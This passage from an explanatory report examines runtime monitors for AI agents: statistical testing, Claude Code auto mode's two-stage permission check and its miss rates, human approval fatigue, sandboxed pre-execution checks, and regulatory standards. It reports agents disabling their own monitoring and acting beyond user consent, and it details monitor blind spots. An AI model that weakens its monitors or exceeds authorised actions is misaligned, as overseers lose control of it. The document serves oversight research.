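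The shop needs fewer test cases if it separately measures how often the agent proposes an improper refund and how often the monitor allows one, since an improper refund goes out only when both happen. Suppose the agent proposes no improper refunds in 300 random cases, and the monitor blocks all 300 improper refunds that testers constructed. Each rate is then at most about 1% with 95% confidence. Their product is at most about 1 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence because either bound could be wrong. This works only if the constructed refunds resemble the ones the agent would really propose. If testers only delete confirmations, but the agent's actual mistakes involve ambiguous confirmations, the second rate doesn't measure how often the monitor would miss those mistakes.

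An exact rule with a proof doesn't need such counts for its logic. It still needs them for the software that supplies its facts.

### Repeating the tests after a change

When the written policy changes, the team has to write new rules and new expected verdicts. When the team adds a tool, such as one for store credit, it has to check that the monitor intercepts calls to that tool. An exact refund rule stays valid under a new model version, but the new version may phrase things differently, which can affect any check that reads text or uses a threshold based on old scores. The team then has to collect new traces and restart its count of violation-free cases.

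The agent also has to be unable to change its monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents have weakened their own monitoring while carrying out routine instructions.

### What operators have disclosed

The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In its "auto mode", a language model replaces the person who would otherwise approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the check:

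1. Actions that can't change anything, and edits to files inside the project, run without a check by the model.
2. For everything else, a fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software turns to a person.

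The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. This prevents the agent's explanations, or text an attacker has planted in the results, from getting an action approved. The checker in OpenAI's Codex also reads shortened tool results and can run read-only queries, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

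Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports further tests. In one of them, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check, then retested it after Anthropic had made changes. The only test in the next table without Anthropic's involvement used AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks such as cleaning up old code branches. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports the results.

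| Test cases | Bad actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | not measured | 0.4% | Anthropic |
| 52 real actions that went too far | 17% | not measured | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | 5.7% | not measured | Anthropic |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not measured | Anthropic |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% | not measured | Apollo with Anthropic |
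| 253 actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% | 19.8% | outside researchers |

The 17% corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. Deciding whether a shop's customer has confirmed a refund is the same problem.

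Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from actions that never reached the check. Of the 253 actions, 160 reached the model, which allowed 70.3% of the bad ones. These figures imply that 51 of the 115 bad actions that went through were of kinds that auto mode allows without sending them to the model, so the check lacked complete mediation. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the tasks, which were ambiguous by design, and from how the researchers decided what the user had authorised. A language model first labelled what was authorised, and people verified its labels. The test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has since changed the check, so 81% isn't an estimate of how the current version performs in normal use.

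At a false-reject rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 checked calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false reject if the errors were independent. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found a refusal in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from incorrect ones.

### Are people a better check?

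Anthropic's strongest evidence for auto mode is a comparison with human approval. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and once replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

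The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than developers with real projects. But real users approve 97% of requests, which suggests that they aren't very careful either. Breeden's *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, which concerns banks and insurers, cites psychological studies in which people who watch for rare failures stop noticing them. It recommends having a model compare sampled messages with a list of statements that should be true of a compliant message, and sending only the doubtful messages to people. It also warns that a fallback to human staff works only if those people are trained and immediately available, which a company that has replaced its call centre can't assume.

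Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose the mode themselves, perhaps according to the task, and a language model graded the harm.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its models with planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average without it, so fewer than one success in 720 was expected anyway. The attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. Counted as 72 independent cases, they support an upper bound of 4% on the attack success rate, rather than the 0.4% that 720 independent cases would support.

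### Commands with hidden effects

A check that reads only the request cannot detect some failures. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for, but a deployment tool also overwrote a source file in one task and a database script also deleted three tables in the other.

The approval system in *Shall We Approve?* first runs the command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and gives a language model a short report of what changed. It blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to finish each task. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, and the slowest 5% took more than 6.4. Without the report, the median was 3.3 seconds, but the slowest 5% took more than 11.4. The sandbox added another 0.5 seconds to each allowed command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. The cost rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents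 per task.

These times come from a research test. Anthropic reports no latency for auto mode in either of its two accounts. The shop could use the same idea for scripts but not for refunds, because it can only see what a customer does with a refund by paying it.

### How strong is the research?

The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues, which covers 38 studies, also rates the evidence for nine principal claims with GRADE, a scale from medicine with the levels High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Seven claims received Very Low, meaning further studies are likely to find substantially different numbers. These include the claims that rule enforcement can reach 100% compliance in closed domains and that probabilistic monitors give early warnings. No claim reached High, and no independent group has replicated any of the nine at several sites.

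Neither of the two claims rated "Moderate" is about whether a runtime check works. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a 2024 safety benchmark, a result too old to describe current agents. The other is that language models write temporal logic with correct syntax more than 90% of the time, but formulas with correct syntax can still be wrong.

Even these ratings may be too high. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low", but Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "High" because they consider a benchmark closer to a controlled study. They say readers who disagree should lower each rating by one level.

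The review also has weaknesses. One person selected the studies and didn't keep the individual records. In September 2026, three of the authors screened the results of a repeated search. They agreed well, but they found 11 relevant works that the review had missed, including Ferrando's *Watchdogs and Oracles*. They also judged three of the four studies that support the claim about syntax to be outside the review's scope.

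Some of the review's advice relies on best cases. It recommends probabilistic monitoring partly because of ProbGuard's 15.84-second warning, the longest average among the driving scenarios. The review is more useful on what researchers leave out. Of six runtime systems it compared, only AgentSpec reported its overhead in units of time, and none of the 38 studies measured how much the overhead lengthens a whole task.

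### What law and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and companies must keep these logs for at least six months. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on the system's performance after it goes on sale.

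These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). None of the three articles has separate requirements for generative components or sets a maximum failure rate for checks, so a company could comply with Article 12 even if its logs contain wrong answers from its system.

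In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which recommends monitoring systems in production and having a way to override them or switch them off. A 2024 companion document on generative AI suggests, for example, verifying the sources a model cites. But it doesn't specify how a monitor should decide whether to allow a tool call, or how many false accepts are tolerable.

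Aviation has a much more specific standard. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers unmanned aircraft with components not certified by the usual methods. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active. The standard prescribes a design like Simplex, with a trusted monitor, a switch and a trusted backup called the recovery function. One stated benefit is that engineers can update the uncertified component with fewer changes to the certification, which would suit a language model that its supplier keeps replacing.

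The standard requires designers to measure every delay from the sensor's input to the completed recovery, and to detect failures of the monitor itself. It recommends, but doesn't require, that the specification state an acceptable false-alarm rate. It also advises against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed component.

Its central requirement is that the designer use the system only in situations where the monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. If M is the set of situations that meet the first condition and R the set that meet the second, the designer must compute their overlap, M ∩ R. For the shop, refunds on recorded orders are in the overlap, because a monitor can check the amount and a fixed form can take over. Advice about descaling a kettle is in neither set.

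The ASTM standard lists machine learning among the possible uncertified components, and its examples include a neural network that helps to fly an aircraft. Its requirements don't discuss generative models, and they assume inputs that software can test for plausibility, such as a compass reading between 0 and 360 degrees. A customer's reply has no such range. A shop that applied the coverage requirement literally could let its agent propose refunds but would have to stop it from giving advice in its own words.
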